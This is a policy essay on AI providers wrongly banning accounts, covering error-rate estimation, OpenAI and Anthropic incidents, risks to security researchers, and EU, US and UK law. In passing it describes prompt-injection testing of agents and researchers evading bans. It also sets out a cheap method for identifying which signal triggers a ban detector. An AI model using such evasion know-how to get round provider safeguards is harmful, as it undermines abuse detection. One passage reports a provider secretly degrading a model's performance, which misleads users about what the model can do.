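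Reviewers who know that a colleague banned an account may defer to that decision. To avoid this, the provider can remove the decision from the file and mix in accounts that it never banned. It should draw the sample within days of the bans, before it deletes the evidence. When a transcript is ambiguous, it should ask the account holder for context that would not appear in the traffic, such as a contract for a penetration test.

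The reviewers' own mistakes matter most when wrongful bans are rare. Suppose 0.8% of bans are wrong, and reviewers recognise 80% of those but also clear 2% of the justified bans. They would then report that 2.62% of bans were wrong, more than three times the true figure. The provider can estimate the reviewers' error rates by adding test accounts whose history it knows, such as accounts its own staff used to imitate an attack. It can then correct the result:

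(2.62% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 0.8%

If reviewers clear 2.5% of justified bans rather than the estimated 2%, the correction will be badly wrong. When the measured rate is low, the method therefore needs many test accounts or a second independent reviewer.

Reviewers should also judge separately whether the user broke a rule and whether a milder sanction would have been enough. Most of the OpenClaw users whom Google reinstated had broken its rule, so counting them as false positives would treat an excessive penalty as a detection error.

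### Figures from other companies

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for bans or appeals. It does list government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI also reports under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online services that requires data on moderation and complaints. These data aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's half-yearly totals. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they cover only users in the EU and a list of services that includes ChatGPT but not the API, through which many agents run. OpenAI also records warnings as suspensions, so a successful complaint about a "suspension" may concern a user who never lost access. Anthropic's European figures are also limited, covering only some features of its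 Claude.ai service, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Google did not say how many Antigravity accounts it restored in February, so an error rate can't be calculated for that episode either.

Social media platforms overturn a much larger share of the decisions that users contest. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that online platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of 165 million contested decisions. But those decisions include removing posts or making them less visible, as well as suspending accounts. People may also be quicker to contest the removal of a single post when they can see exactly what the platform objected to. The 30% figure shows that large companies can reverse decisions on a huge scale, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI providers ban the wrong person.

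Outside reviewers have struggled to check account suspensions even where the law gives them a role. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of disputes between users and platforms. In the vast majority of suspension cases, the platforms were "unable or unwilling" to hand over the content the centre needed for an independent review. An outside audit of AI bans would run into the same problem unless the provider agreed to open its records.

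### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. OpenAI said on its status page that it was restoring access and working through the effects on subscriptions and credits. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a log kept by a monitoring service, lists the incident as minor and lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes. According to the log, users whose access was restored received an email. Neither page gives the number of accounts suspended or the cause.

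OpenAI fixed the error for these users in bulk. A provider that corrects mistakes this way may never record an appeal, so its overturn rate can look low in the month when it wrongly suspended the most people. Providers should report these corrections separately.

Some users think appealing quickly made things worse for them. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, describes getting an automatic rejection after appealing at once, and says people who waited got their accounts back. OpenAI's support staff then said they could not override a final decision or review it again.

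OpenAI staff replied in the thread that this ban came a day before the mass error and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. Madbaron's recollection fits that timing, since Madbaron wrote that the bans came "probably on Thursday" and the error happened on Friday 5 June. The error may therefore not have caused this ban. But OpenAI's answers were confusing, because the same staff member first dated the event to 5 July, apparently by mistake, and suggested that the account needed an individual review, then ruled one out.

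If anyone in the faulty batch appealed and lost before OpenAI found the problem, a rule against second reviews could make the mistake permanent. OpenAI could prevent this by automatically reopening every appeal it rejected while the fault was active.

More complaints followed later that month. In the forum thread *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber of more than three years says that OpenAI suspended the account on 25 June, four days after the subscription renewed. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) confirms a fault on the same day, but it ended subscriptions rather than suspending accounts. Some users may have confused the two, but that does not easily explain this subscriber's case, because OpenAI replied to the appeals that its original decision stood.

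### When a whole company loses access

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that staff lost the integrations, saved skills and conversation histories they relied on for daily work. Anthropic's email cited its Usage Policy but did not identify the violation, and offered a Google Form for appeals. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the ban appears to have been a false positive.

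OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the suspension to automated safeguards, but its summary is AI-generated. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic said in an email that its team had reviewed the automated signals. If so, the reviewers missed the mistake, possibly because their review was too brief.

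In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an anonymous employee of an agricultural technology company, describes a similar ban. About 70 people there reportedly received suspension emails on a Monday. Each email invited its recipient to appeal personally, so the employee first looked for a cause in their own recent activity. Colleagues realised that the ban covered everyone only after they compared notes on Slack. Even the administrators were banned, and they had received no warning. The company was still waiting for an answer a day later. Nobody has confirmed this account, and Anthropic may have had a reason the employee did not know about.

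One mistake of this kind can greatly affect the statistics. If Anthropic counts every member's account separately, 600 mistaken bans of 70-person companies would produce all 42,000 overturns in early 2026. In that case, a better procedure for organisations could prevent most of the wrongful bans. When the provider re-reviews a random sample of bans, it should therefore treat each organisation as one decision, because 70 accounts banned for a single shared cause provide much less information than 70 unrelated ones.

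The methods that providers use to find reseller networks can also flag legitimate companies, because a company's staff share a payment card, a network address and working hours. These signals can show that the accounts belong together, but not whether the company is legitimate. If one employee asks for malware, the provider usually has good grounds to suspend that employee's login and ask the administrator for an explanation, but much weaker grounds to suspend the company's other accounts.

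Banning a whole organisation is easier to defend when the organisation may be fake. A reseller can register a company, buy 70 seats and sell them to strangers, and suspending one login would barely affect it. The provider can often tell a real company from a fake one by checking whether the company existed before it bought the plan, whether it has a working website, and whether its staff use the model for related work. These checks take minutes, which is little compared with the harm an organisation-wide ban can do to a real company.

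When Anthropic pauses an organisation, members whose own accounts are in good standing can now see which organisation is on hold and request a review. This would have saved the agricultural firm's employees some confusion, though it does not shorten the wait.

### What individual complaints can show

Forum complaints cannot show how many people a provider has wrongly banned. People who were rightly banned have a reason to say they did nothing wrong, and one widely shared screenshot of a Claude ban notice was fake. Innocent people usually don't know what triggered their ban. Angry posts also prompt more angry posts, while someone who gets an account back within an hour may never mention the ban.

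The blog post *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* is a typical example of this uncertainty. Its author, who paid €220 a month for a Max plan, had left Claude Code working in the background when it returned an error saying that Anthropic had disabled "this organization", although he was a single user. He believes his work on a file of standing instructions for Claude Code triggered the ban. The post is good evidence of what he saw and lost, but weak evidence of the cause, because the error message gave no reason and he had to guess.

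Complaints are most useful when the provider confirms them or independent records match them. OpenAI's June notice meets that standard. Belo's case comes close, since Anthropic reversed the ban and a named executive described it publicly. But cases like Belo's are unusual because they attract attention. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Anthropic acted on its own or because of the bad publicity. If publicity sped up the review, a firm without a large following should expect to wait longer than 15 hours.

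### Who is exposed and what they lose

Travellers and VPN users are especially at risk because Anthropic can ban an account created from an unsupported location. A Canadian who signs up during a work trip to an unsupported country breaks this rule without trying to evade it, and so, apparently, does a Canadian at home whose VPN routes her traffic through that country. VPN users may also share a server with people whose accounts the AI provider has already banned. The complaints about Russian passports raise a related problem for people who have moved abroad.

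There are no good data on how often providers ban accounts by mistake. AI Productivity's *Claude Is Banning Paid Accounts Within Seconds of Signup* describes people who paid for a plan and received the invoice and the ban notice together. The site lists VPN use among common causes of such flags but offers no evidence that it caused these bans. A provider that can reject an account within a minute could run the check before charging the customer.

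Losing the fees already paid is the most visible harm of a ban, but often not the largest. Anthropic lets banned users on its individual plans log in to export their data, although it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. An export saves the text of old conversations but does not restore a connection to a company's customer database or an agent's place in an unfinished job.

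Small firms are especially exposed because they often depend on one provider and have nobody assigned to prepare for its loss. Suppose a firm earns $4,000 a day from a service that runs on Claude, and a ban would stop the service for five days. If the firm puts the chance of a mistaken ban at 1% a year, its expected loss is $200 a year (1% × 5 × $4,000). Maintaining a second provider might cost $3,000 a year in engineering time, so the firm may reasonably decide against it. The provider can reduce this risk for thousands of customers by warning administrators or answering their appeals faster.

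If five days without revenue would bankrupt the firm or drive customers away for good, a backup works as insurance and can be worth more than the average loss it would prevent. It also covers ordinary outages, which are probably more common than mistaken bans.

### Researchers who test the models

Safety and security researchers face a greater risk of being wrongly banned than most users because their work requires requests that would normally break the rules. To test whether instructions on a web page can make an agent leak passwords, a researcher has to build many hostile pages and record which ones succeed. In the provider's logs, this looks much like preparing an attack.

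*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. According to the brief, companies often block such work through their terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The brief is based on a 2024 paper that predates the current programmes for approved cybersecurity users, so conditions have since improved for some people.

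Some banned researchers open new accounts or use proxy servers to continue their tests, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. HackerOne has an interest in protecting researchers because it runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws. Evading a ban breaks the provider's rules even if the ban was a mistake, so researchers who return this way give the provider a second reason to ban them.

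Evading a ban may also carry legal risk in the United States. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Researchers and companies have proposed several safe harbours, which are rules that would protect people who test AI systems in good faith.

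The US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201 every three years. In 2024, it refused one for research on the trustworthiness of AI systems because it thought the problem fell outside that section (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw some benefit in the decision but warned that other research techniques could still lead to liability (*A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*). For example, breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal, because existing protections are for security research.

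The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the proposals for the new round into ten classes. The first comments are due by 7 December 2026, and opponents have until February 2027 to respond. The Office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the current protection for security research should continue. Exemptions from this round would run from October 2027 to October 2030, so researchers cannot expect new protection from it for almost a year.

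The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress create a safe harbour for AI research. Companies can also offer one voluntarily. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard commitment for companies that want outsiders to test their AI systems. Those that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers whom others sue, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Both run their own programmes for outside testers and set their own conditions. Anthropic, for example, requires researchers not to disclose a flaw to anyone else until they receive notice from the company.

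Protection from lawsuits would not restore a banned researcher's account. In their 2024 paper, Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore asked developers to protect good-faith researchers from suspension as well. The main objection is that criminals would also call themselves researchers. A provider can't tell from a transcript who is a real researcher, but it can ask for a description of the project in advance, limit the tests to a separate account, and check afterwards whether the researcher reported their findings.

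A provider also has a conflict of interest when it decides who counts as a researcher, because a good test may embarrass it. A university or another outside body could vouch for applicants instead. Without some such protection, cautious researchers may test open-weight models, where nobody can close their accounts, and leave flaws in the leading closed models for attackers to find.

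## Notice, reasons and appeal in practice and in law

To get a mistaken ban reversed, a customer has to know what the provider thinks she did. On 9 July 2026, an OpenAI user tried to log in and got an error saying the account "has been deleted or deactivated". According to the user's post in *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI also sent an email about activity its policies did not permit, and ended the organisation's access immediately. The user appealed the same day and lost, again without an explanation.

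OpenAI told another user slightly more, but the only reason it gave was "Cyber Abuse" (*Account Deactivated for "Cyber Abuse"*). A security tester could respond by describing her work and attaching a client's contract, but a firm with 40 developers would still not know which of them to ask or which week's logs to read.

### The procedure at each company

OpenAI commits to very little in advance. Under its *Transparency & content moderation* policy, updated in May 2026, the company "may notify you with details and reasons" and may reassess the case if the user appeals. It does promise to reverse the sanction if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action, which could discourage an innocent user from appealing twice.

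OpenAI users can appeal through a link in the notice or, if they can't open the email, through a web form. The company asks for their user and organisation IDs, a description of how they used the service and, if someone may have broken into the account, the dates and any unfamiliar charges. It promises an answer "as promptly as possible" and gives a target only in Britain, where its *UK Online Safety Act* page sets 10 business days, or longer for complex cases.

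Anthropic's Safeguards team decides appeals, with no stated deadline. Users can contest a warning by email before it leads to a ban. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on violations across the whole API account, so a firm may receive one because of a single end user. The firm should check its logs before replying.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Antigravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Belo's notice cited the Usage Policy but no particular violation | Sometimes a category, such as "cyber abuse" | The February notices cited the terms but not the tool |
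| How to appeal | Form behind the banned account's login | Link in the notice, or a web form | Form on which the user acknowledges the rule |
| Time to a decision | No deadline; Anthropic warns of delays | 10 business days is the British target | From three days to no answer, according to users |
| Data and money | Users can export data, with possible restrictions | One user reports losing access to about $400 of credit | Some users say Google kept charging them |

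A user posting in *My account has been deactivated* reported a $400 loss and said OpenAI sent no warning. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms ruled out refunds for subscribers it removed for breaking the rules. Refusing a refund may be fair when the subscriber committed fraud, but the provider has to be right about the violation.

OpenAI handles suspensions over age checks in Italy much better. Customers there have 60 days to complete the check, and if they miss the deadline, OpenAI disables the account only until they finish. They know the rule, the deadline and how to get the account back. OpenAI can be this clear because neither an honest adult nor a child trying to get around the check learns anything dangerous from the notice.

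### Whether users can know the rules

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. Anthropic's terms were the most extensive, followed by OpenAI's, while Google's had only a few specific clauses in each area. The method favours Anthropic somewhat, because the researchers started with its clauses and checked the other companies' terms against them.

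Detailed rules can still leave users unsure what is allowed. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms said its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, yet the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. A developer of a medical agent could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI permits it.

The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, scored companies on whether they justified enforcement decisions and allowed appeals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced those criteria with ones on enforcement statistics and regional differences in policy. The statistics are valuable, but a company can now earn the point for them by publishing its ban total, without telling banned users why they were banned.

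### What secrecy protects

A reseller who learned that the provider had linked 500 of its accounts through one payment card would buy more cards, and a user who received a warning could copy data before the ban.

But a large operator can often work out which signal triggered a ban without being told. Suppose one of 16 account features, such as the payment card, server or browser settings, triggers the ban. The operator opens four new accounts and changes a different set of eight features in each. With the right sets, the combination of accounts that survive identifies the feature. At $5 an account, the test costs $20. Real detectors combine several signals, and a provider can confuse the results by waiting and banning many accounts together. Still, the provider's silence hurts a customer with a single account most, because she can't experiment.

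A provider can also disclose some facts and withhold others.

| What the notice includes | How it helps an innocent customer | What it teaches an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | She can explain her work | Usually little, since abusers know what they did |
| The key, project or end user, and the dates | She can check her logs and cancel a stolen key | Which of several operations the provider has noticed |
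| A short summary of the activity | She can correct a misreading | Roughly how much the provider saw |
| The detection signal | She can contest a false link to another account | What to change next time |

For most bans, providers could safely give the first two. The malware author gains almost nothing from reading that he broke the rule on malware, while a company whose key was stolen may learn about the theft from the notice. But an espionage group with several cover identities could work out from even a date which identity the provider has found, so the provider could keep that notice vague and record why.

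Naming the rule doesn't help a user whom the provider has wrongly linked to a banned account. To contest the decision, she would need to know about the link, which the provider wants to hide. British courts face a similar problem with secret intelligence, and in some cases appoint a special advocate, a lawyer who sees the secret material and argues for the affected person without revealing it to them. A provider could give that job to a reviewer outside the team that built the detector.

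The worry that banned users will copy their data is weaker for agents than for chat. An agent framework usually keeps the model's replies on the operator's own machine, so someone who used an agent to write malware already has the malware. Withholding data after a ban mainly hurts people whose conversations exist only on the provider's servers. The provider can cut off access to the model and then allow an export, unless the conversations are dangerous or, as in distillation, are what the user wanted to collect.

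### Limits that users could not see

A provider can restrict its customers without notifying them. Anthropic placed undisclosed limits on AI-development work in its Fable 5 model and reversed that policy in June 2026.

If a provider limits a model's performance on certain tasks without telling users, an engineer who gets poor results can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, her instructions were poor, or the provider has held the model back. She may pay for an agent to retry a job that it will never do well. She can't appeal against the limit or take the work elsewhere because she doesn't know about it. A researcher who compares models may also publish a false result.

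Anthropic had a possible safety argument for keeping the limit secret, since people who don't know about a limit are less likely to look for a way around it. But large customers measure results, as Zhipu's staff did before they gave up on Fable. A hidden limit would probably have gone unnoticed longest among ordinary users, who had no reason to run such tests.

### Whether explanations change behaviour

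Research on social media suggests that explanations can prevent some repeat violations. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts. When moderators explained a removal, the user was less likely to have another post removed later. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people. The study was observational, so other differences between communities may partly account for the result, but it suggests that useful explanations need not take much effort.

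Many users need an explanation. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, also from 2019, Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, and 37% did not understand why. The Antigravity user with the quota extension had the same problem, and one more line in Google's first notice might have prevented his second suspension.

Fair treatment may matter as well as information. In *Social Media Governance* (2021), Tom Tyler, Matthew Katsaros and colleagues surveyed Facebook users whose posts the company had removed. Those who felt Facebook had treated them fairly were less likely to break its rules again. People who respect rules may be more inclined to call a procedure fair, so the fairness may not have caused all the difference.

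Offering an appeal does not by itself persuade people that a system is fair. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several appeal designs in an online experiment. None made participants see the decision as fairer or more accountable than having no appeal at all. Many participants used the appeal to object to automated moderation itself. For a wrongly banned customer, though, the main value of an appeal is the chance to get her account back.

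These studies cover people who broke a site's rules but might be willing to follow them. An explanation is unlikely to change the behavior of a hacking group like ShinyHunters. It could help much more with subscribers who misunderstood which tools their plan covered, or with developers whose own users caused the trouble.

### When a machine also decides the appeal

Meta has gone further than the AI providers in automating both bans and appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

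Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost her group's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta's staff, without success until the *New York Times* intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

Meta says its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools banned the five accounts in the newspaper's story. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether the same kind of tool should decide appeals, since an appeal is useful because the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the first.

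Suppose human moderators wrongly ban 1,000 people, all of whom appeal, and a second person reverses 70% of the bans. That leaves 300 wrongful bans. Now suppose a new automated tool wrongly bans only 870 people, who also all appeal, but a similar tool decides the appeals. Because it misreads most of the same evidence in the same way, it reverses only 20% of the bans, which leaves 696 in place, more than twice as many as under human review.

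Human review costs money but is feasible. About 74 full-time reviewers, spending ten minutes on each appeal, could have handled the 398,000 that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026. Software could still sort the cases, restore accounts that were obviously banned by mistake and collect the evidence, as long as a person considered every appeal before the company rejected it.

### Appeals outside the company

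In the EU, users of online platforms can take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The European Commission has reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Appeals Centre Europe ruled for users even more often, overturning more than three-quarters of the decisions it reviewed, according to its first report, published in 2025. That figure includes cases that users won by default because the platform had not sent the disputed content. The figures show that companies' internal appeals miss many mistakes that an outsider would correct, but neither percentage is an error rate for ordinary bans.

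A user who wins may still not get the account back, because the dispute bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about suspended accounts on six social media and video sites, but not on any AI service. An AI provider that agreed to such reviews would have to show the reviewer private conversations, so it would need the user's consent and a way to protect other people named in them.

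### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA) has detailed rules on bans that vary by type of service. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and an online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public.

| Article | Duty | Services covered |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain in the terms how moderation works, and enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately | All online intermediaries |
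| 17 | Give the affected user clear and specific reasons | Hosting services |
| 20 | Offer a free complaint for at least six months; qualified staff must supervise decisions, which may not be solely automated | Online platforms |
| 21 | Engage with certified out-of-court bodies | Online platforms |
| 23 | After a warning, suspend users who often post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable time | Online platforms |
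| 34–42 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for audits and give researchers data | The largest platforms and search engines |

Hanson ran her business in the EU, so if no person took part in rejecting her appeal, Meta probably broke Article 20. That article does not clearly protect a Claude or ChatGPT user in the same position, because an AI chat may not count as an online platform.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies partly because it can search the web. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page says ChatGPT's search function averaged 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2026, well over the threshold of 45 million. The extra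 duties that come with designation apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

Those duties concern risks to society and don't give a banned user a right to reasons for the ban. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They argue that OpenAI may have to cover chat in its risk assessment anyway, because it is a system related to search.

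The designation could still help outsiders count wrongful bans. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks. Those risks include harm to fundamental rights, so a researcher could argue that mistaken bans on a large scale are one of them and ask for a random sample of cases. OpenAI could reply that bans from chat are unrelated to the search engine.

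A ChatGPT user's right to reasons under Article 17 depends on whether ChatGPT is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is, because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build. They also argue that search engines in general are hosting services, though legal scholars disagree on this. Their argument from storage is more convincing for an account that keeps uploaded files than for an API that returns an answer and deletes the request.

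OpenAI says in its EU report, which leaves out its API, that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act. Anthropic says in its own report that the official forms don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. In 2025 it calculated that its EU user numbers were "well below" the threshold for the strictest duties. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers its designated services, such as Search and YouTube, which do not include Gemini. People who run agents through an API therefore have the least clear protection.

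Article 17 also applies only when a company acts because information that the user provided is illegal or breaks its terms. That includes a ban for a prompt asking for malware, but probably not one for signing up in an unsupported country or sharing a login. The article makes exceptions for high-volume deceptive commercial content, which could cover some spam networks, and for some official orders.

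Where the article applies, the company must tell the user which facts it relied on, which rule the user's information broke and why, how to seek redress and, where relevant, whether it used automation. Merely citing a usage policy would be hard to defend. The German civil-rights group GFF has complained that YouTube breaks this requirement by giving generic explanations that don't address the circumstances of each case. A provider may also owe reasons for cutting off access to one feature or model, since that may count as a partial suspension of the service. It is less certain whether it owes them for slowing a user's traffic.

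The DSA also bars companies from relying solely on automated tools for their user contact point. OpenAI directs EU users to an AI chat but also offers a telephone number. A user who thinks a company has broken the DSA can complain to a national regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic serve the EU through Irish companies, so the Irish regulator would normally take the lead on individual rights.

### EU rules for business users

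A second EU law, the 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users, gives firms stronger rights than the DSA. A platform that suspends a business has to give its reasons by the time the suspension starts. It normally has to give 30 days' notice before closing an account, but it can skip the notice period if the law requires it to or if the business has repeatedly broken the terms. The business can explain its side through the platform's complaints process, and a platform that finds it made a mistake has to restore access without undue delay.

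The regulation covers services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as online marketplaces and app stores. A developer who sells through an app store inside a chatbot might qualify. Most firms that build agents would not qualify, because they buy the model's outputs and find their own customers. The regulation therefore excludes the developers who depend most on an API, even though its rules would suit them best. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation.

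### Automated decisions and the drivers' cases

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Uber drivers have used this right to challenge account closures. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its staff had made the decisions. A court in Amsterdam accepted that claim in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to tell the drivers more about how it had reached the decisions.

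A provider therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by saying, as Anthropic reportedly did in Belo's case, that its team reviewed the automated signals. A court would examine what the reviewer read, how long the review took and how often reviewers disagree with the system. In a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. By analogy, a classifier's score might count as an automated decision if reviewers nearly always follow it.

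In 2025, the same court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that the GDPR lets a person demand an understandable explanation of how a company used her data to reach an automated decision. If the company says the explanation would expose a trade secret, a court or regulator weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

Article 22 protects only individuals, so a firm like Belo could not rely on it even if it were European. A driver who loses his income can also more easily show a serious effect than someone who loses access to a chatbot. A freelancer who earns her living with a coding agent would fall somewhere between them. Whatever the reason for the ban, a person covered by the GDPR can request a copy of her personal data, which may help her work out what happened. The provider must normally respond within a month.

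### Contract law and Section 230 in the United States

American users mostly depend on a contract written by the provider, which usually limits what it owes if it suspends an account by mistake. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Someone on a $20-a-month plan could therefore recover at most $240, even if she lost a client worth thousands. Large customers can negotiate notice periods and higher caps.

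Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects online services. Courts have often used it to dismiss lawsuits by people banned from social media, because it shields companies' decisions about other people's content. But in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed contract claims to go ahead because they rested on what Meta had promised its users. A provider that promised 30 days' notice and gave none might face a similar claim, so providers have a reason to say only that they "may" give notice.

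How far Section 230 applies to AI bans is unsettled. A ban for what a user typed looks much like a social media ban, because the prompt is her own content, but the law fits less well when the ban is for what an agent did with the model's own answers. The question may rarely matter, because a user has to identify a promise the provider broke before the provider needs Section 230's immunity.

### What British banks now owe their customers

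British banks used to have to give most customers two months' notice before closing an account, but usually didn't have to give a reason. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, they must give at least 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. They must also tell the customer how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it.

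Under the rules, a bank can close an account faster if it suspects serious crime, and it must not give an explanation that would break the law, for instance by alerting a suspected money launderer to an investigation. The bank must normally explain its decision unless it has a particular reason not to, whereas most AI providers' terms require an explanation only in particular cases.

AI providers could adopt the same principle with shorter notice periods, because losing a bank account can stop someone from receiving wages, while a banned AI customer can usually buy access to a similar model the same day. Ninety more days of flat-price agent traffic could also cost the provider a lot. But Anthropic gave subscribers less than a day's notice before it moved OpenClaw to metered billing, and a month at the metered price would have cost it little. Providers could keep immediate bans for suspected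 attacks, stolen cards and similar cases, and give notice when they only want to change what a plan covers.

### When a government orders the cutoff

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside and outside the country, from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

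Anthropic probably had no quick way to obey the order more narrowly, because most users had never given it proof of nationality and many shared a company's API key with foreign colleagues. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that security firms depend on staff from abroad, so even a ban that applied only to foreigners would have cut off some of their staff.

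Mythos was in limited release, and many of its users were looking for flaws in their own systems. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". The executives had a commercial interest in getting the models back, but the ban did harm defenders, because any flaw they would have found during its 19 days stayed open longer.

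None of these users had broken a rule, so an appeal to Anthropic's Safeguards team could not have helped them. When a member state authority orders a service to act against illegal content, Article 9 of the EU's DSA calls for the order to include its legal basis, an explanation of why the content is illegal and information on how to seek redress. The article does not cover American export controls. Anthropic could contest the directive or negotiate with the officials behind it, while its customers could only write letters or switch to another model.
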